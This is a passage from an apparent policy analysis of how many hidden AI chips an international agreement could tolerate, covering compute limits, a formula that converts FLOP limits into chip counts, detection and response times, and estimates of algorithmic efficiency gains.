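A violator can start from an existing model. Many developers publish their models' weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file can continue the training. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them have open weights. No agreement can recall those files, and anyone who downloads one can skip the most expensive part of the work.

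Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. They accept that people will keep using these older models and aim only to prevent large modifications. The limit is one fortieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. At a quarter of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would exceed it within three days. Even 16 H100s, the most that the draft allows at one location without monitoring, would reach it in about ten weeks if they ran at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume.

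Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in its original training compute would. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of the compute used in the original training run, and the highest share they knew of for a general model was about 14 percent. By these estimates, a violator who started with a model trained on 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP might match the performance of one trained on 2 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train such a model. That performance level would correspond to training compute many times above Scher and colleagues' main limit, and also above Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

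Those shares predate the current generation of reasoning models, for which developers have used more compute in post-training. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1, which DeepSeek developed from it, at about 4 × 10²⁴. Both numbers are rounded, but the difference roughly suggests that DeepSeek used several times 10²³ FLOP to turn V3 into R1. If so, the post-training limit would have prohibited one of the best-known improvements of 2025. A violator who copied the published method might need less compute.

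Heim and Koessler recommend leaving post-training out of compute thresholds because no established scaling law relates capability to post-training compute, the amounts are small, and a regulator would have to measure again each time someone fine-tuned a model. The last two reasons matter for a law that makes companies file reports. For an agreement concerned with hidden chips, the small amounts are the problem, because a tolerance based only on training from scratch would leave room for dozens of large post-training runs. Miotti and colleagues avoid setting a number by requiring a license for any modification that increases capability, however much compute it takes, but inspectors can't apply that rule to chips they haven't found.

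A more serious difficulty is the lack of a scaling law for post-training. Researchers have documented its gains well, but nobody can say how much a particular 10²³ FLOP will improve a model. The result depends on the starting model. Heim and Koessler doubt that post-training can make up for an initial training run that is several generations behind, and some methods work better on larger models. Extra training might therefore never make a weak open model dangerous, while a modest amount might make a leading model dangerous. Aguirre warns that closed models will also spread unless their developers can be very sure of keeping them secure. An agreement should probably assume that a state could obtain a strong closed model. On that assumption, 10²³ FLOP is a defensible order of magnitude, though it is more a judgment than a finding.

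### Running many copies of a capable model

Once a model can do dangerous work, a violator can use it without training a new one. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause catastrophe just by running, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. They say the same about AI that can do much of AI development, because it could find algorithms that compensate for a shortage of hardware. Their draft focuses on training because controls on inference would be more intrusive. It therefore depends on an agreement taking effect before either kind of model exists.

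That condition was already in doubt when MIRI explained its limits. Its staff cited anecdotal evidence that AI was significantly speeding up work inside AI companies, and thought models could plausibly do frontier research on their own within a couple of years. They also noted OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Models have become considerably more capable since. Inference may well become the activity that should set the number during the life of an agreement, even if it isn't yet.

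A limit on total operations doesn't suit this activity well because, unlike a training run, AI systems doing research can keep working as long as their chips have power. Speed is a more useful measure. In addition to his limit on total compute, Aguirre proposes capping an AI system's speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and requiring reports above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He equates the reporting level very roughly with 1,000 H100s doing inference. By the same conversion, his cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, and the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s figure from Miotti and colleagues to about 10,000.

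The number of agents, meaning copies of a model that each work through a task on their own, depends on how many one chip can support. A large model may need several chips to hold its weights, but those chips can serve many copies at once. The number of agents per chip changes with the size of the model and how fast each copy has to work. The table shows how many agents two hidden stocks of chips could run under three assumed numbers of agents per chip, chosen only to show how much the result depends on that assumption.

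| Assumed ratio | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chips per agent | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
| One chip per agent | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
| Ten agents per chip | 10,000 agents | 100,000 agents |

An agent can also run all 168 hours of the week, about as many as four full-time employees work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If each agent needs one chip, 10,000 chips would supply as many working hours as 42,000 full-time employees. For most of the estimated range, that is more than the entire skilled workforce.

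Progress depends on more than the number of hours the agents work. They might be worse than good human researchers, or much faster, and thousands of copies of one model could easily pursue the same mistaken idea. They would also need chips for experiments, so a secret project with 1,000 chips would probably have to use many of them to test the agents' ideas. Running more agents would then mean running fewer experiments. How much this would slow the work is one of the main uncertainties about automated research, and it greatly affects how dangerous 1,000 hidden chips would be.

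The results of automated research are also harder to contain than the chips. A better training method fits in a file, and a state could use it later on its declared chips or give it to someone else. MIRI worries that its research restrictions would become harder to verify if many people had access to models that could do AI research. The evidence is strong on what the hardware can do but weak on how much automated research would be dangerous. The proposed speed limits imply between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and reporting would begin at 1,000 or fewer. For a model that could replace a skilled researcher, the low end of that range seems more prudent.

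### Narrow models with dangerous abilities

Some dangerous models could be much smaller than any general one. Heim and Koessler report that biological tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general models. Frontier general models in 2024 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so these tools would take about 10²³ to 10²⁴. An agreement that tried to prevent dangerous biological tools by limiting compute would need a threshold at or below this level, which would cover many ordinary laboratories.

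The evidence is weakest for a compute limit on biological tools. Researchers have not established scaling laws for these tools as they have for general models, and data quality seems to matter much more. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for them. They think the case may be better for language models trained on large amounts of biological sequence data, though research on how those models scale is also scarce. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, did set a separate compute threshold for biological models.

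Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for narrow uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, in some cases even for training runs above their main limit. This fits their aim of preventing superintelligence, since a protein model is unlikely to become one. But their limits would then do little to prevent someone from training a specialized model to help make a pathogen. Aguirre suggests stricter scrutiny for especially risky uses, such as an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and takes no action by itself.

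Counting accelerators is fairly clearly a bad way to prevent this danger, because a violator might need so few and because the compute isn't what makes the model dangerous. Controls on the most hazardous biological data would address it more directly. If negotiators based the tolerance for hidden chips on narrow models, inspectors couldn't enforce it, and it might not prevent the harm anyway.

### Chips held in reserve

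A state may hide chips that it doesn't intend to use while the agreement lasts. Arms-control experts call it breakout when a party abandons its commitments and races to finish before others can stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft leaves breakout times short because it lets existing chips keep running. They estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories.

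The amount of compute that matters here depends on how quickly other states could respond. Suppose a country with 1.12 million H100-equivalents, the number that Koopmanschap and Barten assign to China, withdrew from an agreement and seized all of them. At a quarter of peak speed, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks, if engineers could make them work together. A secret reserve of 10,000 more would shorten that by less than five hours. A reserve would have to number in the hundreds of thousands to shorten the time much.

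Hidden chips matter far more if other states can disable the declared ones, because the hidden chips might then be all the violator has left. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in known facilities partly so that they can be disabled, and they suggest hardware that would let the agreement's council switch chips off remotely. After a shutdown, 10,000 hidden chips would need more than six years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP but only two or three days to perform 10²⁴. As it becomes easier to shut down declared chips, the tolerance for hidden ones therefore has to shrink.

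Scher and colleagues also propose other measures against stockpiling. Their council could cap annual chip production, and inspectors would count broken or surplus chips as working until they had certified the chips' destruction. A reserve would also lose value over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and newer ones keep appearing. But estimating the danger requires guessing about politics as well as technology, since nobody knows how fast governments would act against a state that had just withdrawn from the agreement, or whether they would use force.

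### One number or several

The activities imply quite different amounts of compute, and the estimates are far from equally reliable.

| Activity | Compute implied | Evidence that this amount is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP | More compute reliably gives better models, but nobody knows where danger begins |
| Post-training | About 10²³ FLOP | Large gains are well documented but depend on the starting model |
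| Running copies for AI research | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for months | Hardware speeds are known, the value of the research isn't |
| Training a narrow biological model | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP or less | Weak, and data may matter more |
| Holding a reserve | Hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, or far fewer if declared chips can be disabled | Depends on how fast other states respond |

Negotiators could set a single tolerance based on the prohibited activity that needs the fewest chips. The argument for this is that the same chips can be used for more than one prohibited activity. If 5,000 chips are missing, inspectors can't tell which activity's figure applies, whereas the IAEA can apply its plutonium figure when plutonium is missing. A separate, more generous tolerance for frontier training would be meaningless if the same missing chips could do prohibited post-training. A single number is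 also simpler to negotiate and leaves less room for a state to claim that its missing chips fall under the looser rule.

One argument for separate numbers is that a single tolerance would have to be set by the activity that needs the least compute, which may be the one experts understand least. If that activity were narrow biology, inspectors would have to search for a few hundred missing chips, even though compute may not determine the danger. They would raise so many alarms that governments would start ignoring them. Separate numbers would also allow responses to match the threat. A gap large enough for post-training might justify a review of shipping records within weeks, while a gap large enough to train a new frontier model might justify an immediate inspection.

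For declared chips, separate limits are clearly better, because inspectors can see what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues' separate limits for training and post-training suit these chips. For unaccounted chips, the argument for a single number is stronger, provided that negotiators first exclude any activity they don't mean to prevent by counting chips. The larger amounts can still serve as alarm levels, but they don't make a gap acceptable if it is already big enough for something the agreement forbids.

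The number then depends on the agreement's purpose. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it would come from the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training, or from automated research if models become good enough at it. Under Aguirre's plan, it would be far higher. A cluster running at his speed limit would reach his limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on total compute in about four months, so both limits give roughly 100,000 H100s. Miotti and colleagues have the same limit on total compute, but their speed limit is ten times lower, so reaching it would take about three years. Their speed limit would therefore set the number, at about 10,000 H100s.

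## Turning a compute limit into a number of chips

Inspectors can convert a limit in FLOP into a number of chips if they know how fast hidden chips would work and how long they could run. They divide the size of the prohibited run by the work that one chip can do in that time:

N = C / (r × u × T)

- N is the number of chips a violator needs.
- C is the total number of operations in the prohibited run. It comes from the agreement, and current proposals range from 10²³ FLOP for post-training to 10²⁷ FLOP for a new frontier model.
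- r is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, which the manufacturer publishes.
- u is utilization, the share of the peak that chips achieve in real training. Developers measure it on their own clusters.
- T is the running time in seconds. Negotiators have to estimate it.

Regulators already use this relationship in the other direction, to estimate from hardware how much compute went into a model. The European Commission's research center describes one such method in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gave an early version of the formula for treaty inspections. To find the number of chips, he divided the size of a training run by the operations one chip performs per day and by the number of days, assuming every chip works at full speed.

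Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its peak speed when computing with 8-bit numbers, which gives 990 trillion useful operations per second. One chip performs 7.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so finishing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time takes about 130 chips. The table applies the same speed to other limits and running times.

| Prohibited run | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year | 2 years |
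|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 39 H100s | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 130 | 32 | 16 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 1,300 | 320 | 160 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | 13,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |

If the chips ran at a quarter of peak speed, every chip count in the table would double. Shavit's figures for one-year runs fit the table closely. He calculated 10 H100s for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 82 for Google's PaLM, which took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. He assumed the H100 ran at its full 16-bit speed, which is almost the same as half its 8-bit speed.

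The smaller entries correspond to very little hardware. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips, each equivalent to well over two H100s, so one rack could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three months.

None of these numbers marks a sharp boundary. Baker and colleagues don't give a precise number of chips because doing so could wrongly suggest that researchers know of a specific amount that is significant. They also note that small differences in compute tend to produce small differences in performance, so a violator with 120 chips is about as dangerous as one with 130.

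### The dispute over sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues used this arithmetic to choose how many H100-equivalents anyone may keep together without monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where their draft starts to require approval, and 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where its ban starts. They accept that people could do the smaller run on undeclared chips, but consider the two-year run somewhat impractical. MIRI adds that the two-year run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it.

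The draft has a much smaller safety margin for post-training, where the same 16 chips would reach the limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues say the permitted number may have to fall to 8, but 8 chips would still reach the limit in 146 days. For that to take at least two years, the draft would have to allow only one chip per location.

When MIRI presented the draft online, a commenter objected that a limit of 16 chips was too strict. The commenter considered a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest size at the time, and assumed that each H100 peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieves half of that. At that speed, 16 chips would need about 1,981 years to finish the run. Since runs of that size had not yet caused a catastrophe, the commenter suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would need some 500 years with existing methods, or 50 years if methods became ten times more efficient. MIRI replied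 that its limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which largely explained the disagreement. It also recommended using the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice the speed the commenter used.

Both sides did the arithmetic correctly. Dividing 1,981 years by 500 for the smaller run and by 2 for the faster number format gives almost exactly MIRI's two years, so nearly all of the difference comes from C. MIRI's standard of a two-year run would allow 8,000 chips at one location if the limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the commenter's 64 chips would break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The two sides disagree about which training runs are dangerous, and a more exact calculation of chip numbers can't settle that.

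### How fast the chips work

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise, but developers have learned to train with them, so a cautious inspector would assume that a violator can too. If the violator had to use 16-bit numbers at the same utilization, the 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 260 chips instead of 130.

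The number format also affects how inspectors count operations. Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number in the format used, whichever is higher. Each 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation, so a developer can't double the permitted run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Some newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers at up to twice their 8-bit speed. If 4-bit training becomes practical, H100-equivalents based on 8-bit speed will understate what those chips can do.

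Real training runs fall short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and each other. Scher and colleagues call their assumption of 50 percent utilization "realistic but optimistic". *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, gives a more conservative rule of thumb, in which one H100 performs about 10²¹ FLOP per month at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers. By that rule, a three-month run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 330 chips.

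Negotiators should use a fairly high value for utilization, because overestimating a violator's efficiency makes the tolerance stricter. The possible error is also limited because utilization can't exceed 100 percent. Even a perfectly efficient violator would need 65 H100s for the 90-day run. A violator who spread the chips over several sites would probably need more because of communication losses.

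### Extra work and memory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they do more operations than the model strictly needs. A developer might report a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors have to count this repeated work in both C and u, or in neither. If they leave it out of C but include it in u, they will calculate 130 chips for a run that takes 195.

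Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) point out in *The longest training run* that developers also lose work when broken hardware and software bugs force them to discard half-finished runs. They cite Meta's log from training its OPT model, where engineers reported that they couldn't train for more than a day or two at a time on a cluster of 128 machines. A violator who discarded as much work as they kept would need 260 chips instead of 130, or twice as much time.

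Preparation takes compute too. The European Commission's guidelines require developers to count fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data toward a model's total compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Negotiators need to know whether their limit already includes such work before they add compute for it. For hidden chips, the cautious choice is still to make no allowance for preparation or failures.

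The formula also assumes that the model fits in the chips' memory. The commenter also doubted that a frontier model would fit on 16 H100s. A common rule of thumb is that training takes at least 16 bytes of memory for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model). Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough for about 80 billion parameters. In Shavit's projections, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP suits a model with 280 billion parameters, which would need the memory of at least 56 H100s. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP suits a model with a trillion parameters, which would need at least 200.

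But by Shavit's formula, finishing the smaller of those runs in a year already takes 314 chips, and the larger about 4,000, so memory would limit the violator only if the run lasted more than five years. Memory could matter sooner for post-training, because the largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but a violator can use techniques that adjust only a small share of the parameters and need much less memory. Scher and colleagues still include memory in their limit, so a set of slow chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes in total also has to be monitored.

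### How long the chips can run

The running time can change the number of chips far more than the number format or utilization can, and it is harder to estimate. The usual length of a commercial training run is a poor guide, because a violator with a secret cluster has to worry more about how soon someone will find it than about competitors. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later can use better hardware and methods.

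T should therefore be the time from the start of a hidden run until other states have stopped it. The IAEA's timeliness goals cover only detection. Cochran objected that governments also need time to respond, and his objection applies to chips too. If inspectors took six months to find a cluster and governments took another three to shut it down, the violator would have nine months, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with only about 43 chips.

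The average time to detection is too short to use in the formula, because many violators would go undetected for longer. Suppose that inspectors find hidden clusters after 90 days on average and that the chance of discovery is the same every day. More than a third of the clusters would still be running after 90 days, and a tenth would still be running after about 207 days. To find 90 percent of violators before they finished, the parties would have to use 207 days in the formula, which would lower the number of chips from 130 to about 56.

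Governments also have to stop the run well before the end, because training produces usable intermediate versions of a model, and a violator can copy them to another site before anyone arrives. To stop every run by its halfway point, governments would have to set C at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which halves the number of chips again.

Scher and colleagues' schedule for registering existing clusters follows similar reasoning. Their deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster would reach the post-training limit in a tenth of that time.

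| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP | Days to 10²³ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1.2 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | 12 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | 73 | Year 2 |

The schedule works reasonably well for new training runs but not for post-training. A cluster of 100 chips could exceed the post-training limit eight times before its deadline. We also can't infer much from the deadlines about how long a deliberately hidden cluster could keep running, since its owner wouldn't register it.

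### Fewer chips for longer, or a later start

Shavit calculated that using fewer chips for a prohibited run would lower the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, even if the run took a hundred times as long. In his proposed system, chips would occasionally save a record of the part of the model in their memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for records of a prohibited run. If a violator used half as many chips, each inspection would be half as likely to find one of them, but the run would last through twice as many rounds of inspections.

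He also estimated how many inspectors this would take. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232 inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. To find hidden ones, they rely on signs such as buildings, heat and power lines, which are much easier to see at a large site than at a small one. A violator who halves a hidden cluster and doubles the length of the run is therefore probably harder to catch, which is a strong reason to choose a long T.

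A violator may also benefit from waiting before starting. Sevilla and colleagues calculated when a developer with a fixed deadline should begin. Suppose the work a developer can get for a given sum of money grows exponentially at a rate g per year. A run that starts at time S and ends at a deadline D then does work proportional to e^(gS) × (D − S), which is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. A longer run has to start with older equipment or methods, and a shorter one gives the chips too little time to run.

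At the rate of hardware improvement estimated in 2022, the best length for a training run was about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms shortened it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI's later estimate, which assumes algorithms become three times as efficient each year, is 8.6 months, with a likely range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The hardware in a hidden stock stays the same, so only the methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, the best length for a secret run is about 11 months. A violator who expected inspectors to arrive in two years could start immediately and get two years of work with today's methods. Waiting 13 months and training for the last 11 would instead yield the equivalent of three years of work with today's methods. Idle chips are also harder to find because they use no electricity and give off no heat.

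This model is less reliable for violators than for companies. A violator seldom knows when inspectors will come, so it has more reason to start immediately. Waiting is also less useful if restrictions on research slow the improvement of algorithms. Still, inspectors can't treat missing chips as harmless just because nobody seems to be using them. The safest value for T is the full time from the day the chips disappear to the day governments could shut them down, because a violator might use any part of that period.

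### How much each input matters

Plausible choices of number format and utilization each change the number of chips by about a factor of two. Varying the running time from 30 days to two years changes it by a factor of 24, and varying the limit on new training runs across the proposed range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, changes it by a factor of a thousand. Negotiators would therefore gain little from measuring utilization more precisely before they had agreed on a limit and a detection time.

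Errors in the inputs also multiply. If a violator had twice as long as expected and trained at full peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 32 chips instead of 130. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to look beyond data-center hardware and make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 of these widely sold consumer products.

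The table starts from the 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 130 H100s and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Chips if doubled | Chips if halved | What could change it this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prohibited run (C) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 260 | 65 | A different limit in the agreement |
| Peak speed per chip (r) | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 65 | 260 | 4-bit training on newer chips, or a return to 16-bit training |
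| Share of peak achieved (u) | 50 percent | 65 | 260 | Perfect efficiency, or chips that often wait for data |
| Running time (T) | 90 days | 65 | 260 | Slower or faster detection and response |
| Total work, including failed runs | No failed runs | 260 | Not possible | A violator who discards as much work as they keep |

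## How better algorithms shrink the number

An agreement might prohibit training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP because training a dangerous model takes about that much compute with today's methods. A few years later, better methods might produce the same model with a tenth of the operations. A violator would then need only a tenth of the chips, even though neither the limit nor the speed of the chips had changed.

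Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency. They use "algorithm" loosely to mean almost everything in a training run except the hardware and the number of operations. The term covers the neural network's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters and often the choice of training data.

### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers compare two training methods by measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same level of performance. If the old method takes 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one takes 2.5 × 10²³, the new method is four times as efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also describes the reverse measure, which is how much capability rises when compute is held fixed. The first measure is more useful for hidden chips, because inspectors want to know the smallest stock of chips that could produce a given model.

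The best-known estimate covers 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 models on standard tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. They started from a scaling law of the usual form:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the model's loss, or average prediction error. P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that no model can avoid, and the remaining letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more data than it does, and that both effects grow by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to P × D, so the two growth rates together give the yearly saving in compute.

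Researchers found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year that most writers round to three. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. An inspectorate that planned for a threefold gain could therefore be off by a factor of about two after one year and four after two years.

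The estimate leaves out post-training. It also assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one, which later researchers have disputed.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several later estimates are close to threefold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold rate that researchers derived from the falling price of open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the price-based rate at 3.22-fold, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Prices reflect the cost of running a model, so this estimate is most relevant to violators who use hidden chips for inference.

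Two groups that trained their own models found slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold, most of which these improvements did not explain.

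Gundlach and colleagues think the missing gain comes from methods that work better at larger scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, made up 88 percent of that gain when measured logarithmically. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

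Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they give a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level on an index of test scores, its author fitted a line through the models that had each set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold gain per year, and a subjectively weighted average gives about 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent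 interval from 2 to 200. One commenter on the LessWrong version thought a 16- to 26-fold yearly drop in the cost of reaching a benchmark score was reasonable, but that it overstated progress in algorithms.

| Estimate | What must stay constant | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Test scores, for runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | About 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated from small models | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
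| Ho and colleagues | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Science test score, using the price of running open models | Recent years | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| MIRI | Test scores, including post-training | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates differ in large part because each author counts different things. MIRI's measure is the most relevant to inspectors, because a violator wants a capable finished model and can use any available method to get one. It is also the least certain, because it relies on a few years of outside estimates of training compute, and developers may have tuned later models to do well on tests.

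Separate evidence suggests that post-training matters a lot. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss before post-training, scores on a broad capability index rose by about 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of their improvement didn't depend on better pretraining. Some of the gain at equal loss may have come from using more compute for post-training, but an estimate based on loss alone would miss the whole gain.

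Threefold is therefore a reasonable figure for pretraining, but it is probably too low for everything a violator could do, so tenfold is a sensible case to plan for. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies and guesses how the companies calculate them, but nobody has published the underlying data.

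### The 2026 acceleration at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI released loss figures that it had kept secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use loss before post-training as a shared measure of progress. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed them for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

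Algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times as fast, because loss falls both when a developer improves its methods and when it trains a larger model on more data. The same loss curve could result from a large improvement in methods, or from a modest one combined with much larger training runs, so the curve alone can't show how much of the acceleration came from algorithms. Separating the two would require knowing how much compute went into each model, or retraining the old and new versions at the same scale.

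In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an explanation with some of each. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research to a model that appeared around March 2026. gw says the company also used its unused potential to train several larger models in quick succession. That would fit the flat stretch before the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, while post-training and reasoning improved greatly. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact.

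Other measures don't show the same break. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own index sped up at that point, and Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, though less dramatically than OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

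These data don't justify negotiators multiplying their estimate of yearly progress by seven. But if gw is right, one finished model incorporated two years of research all at once, and a tolerance that assumed steady progress would have been too high for a while.

### The shrinkage formula

If a given capability takes g times less compute each year, the number of chips needed to reach it after t years is

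N(t) = N₀ / gᵗ

where N₀ is the number needed today. The detection time and the speed of the chips stay the same. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 130,000 H100s if it has to finish in 90 days, so suppose that this is the dangerous run. With a threefold yearly gain, the number falls to about 43,000 after one year and 14,000 after two. It drops below 10,000, about the size at which known search methods may stop working reliably, after ln(13) / ln(3), or 2.3 years. With a tenfold gain it does so after 1.1 years.

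| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Below 10,000 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 130,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 | Never |
| 1.1 | 118,000 | 107,000 | 98,000 | 27 years |
| 2 | 65,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 | 3.7 years |
| 3 | 43,000 | 14,000 | 4,800 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 13,000 | 1,300 | 130 | 1.1 years |
| 20 | 6,500 | 330 | 16 | 10 months |

The written limit would still be 10²⁷ FLOP. But after two years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to train the dangerous model, so a violator could train it while staying well below the limit.

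The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues starts with much smaller numbers, since 130 H100s would reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after two years 14 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time. That is fewer than the 16 the draft would let anyone keep together without monitoring. However, the limit is roughly 500 times smaller than the largest training runs of its time, and MIRI did not consider the models from those runs dangerous. Threefold annual gains would take 5.7 years to use up that margin, while 20-fold annual gains would take just over two.

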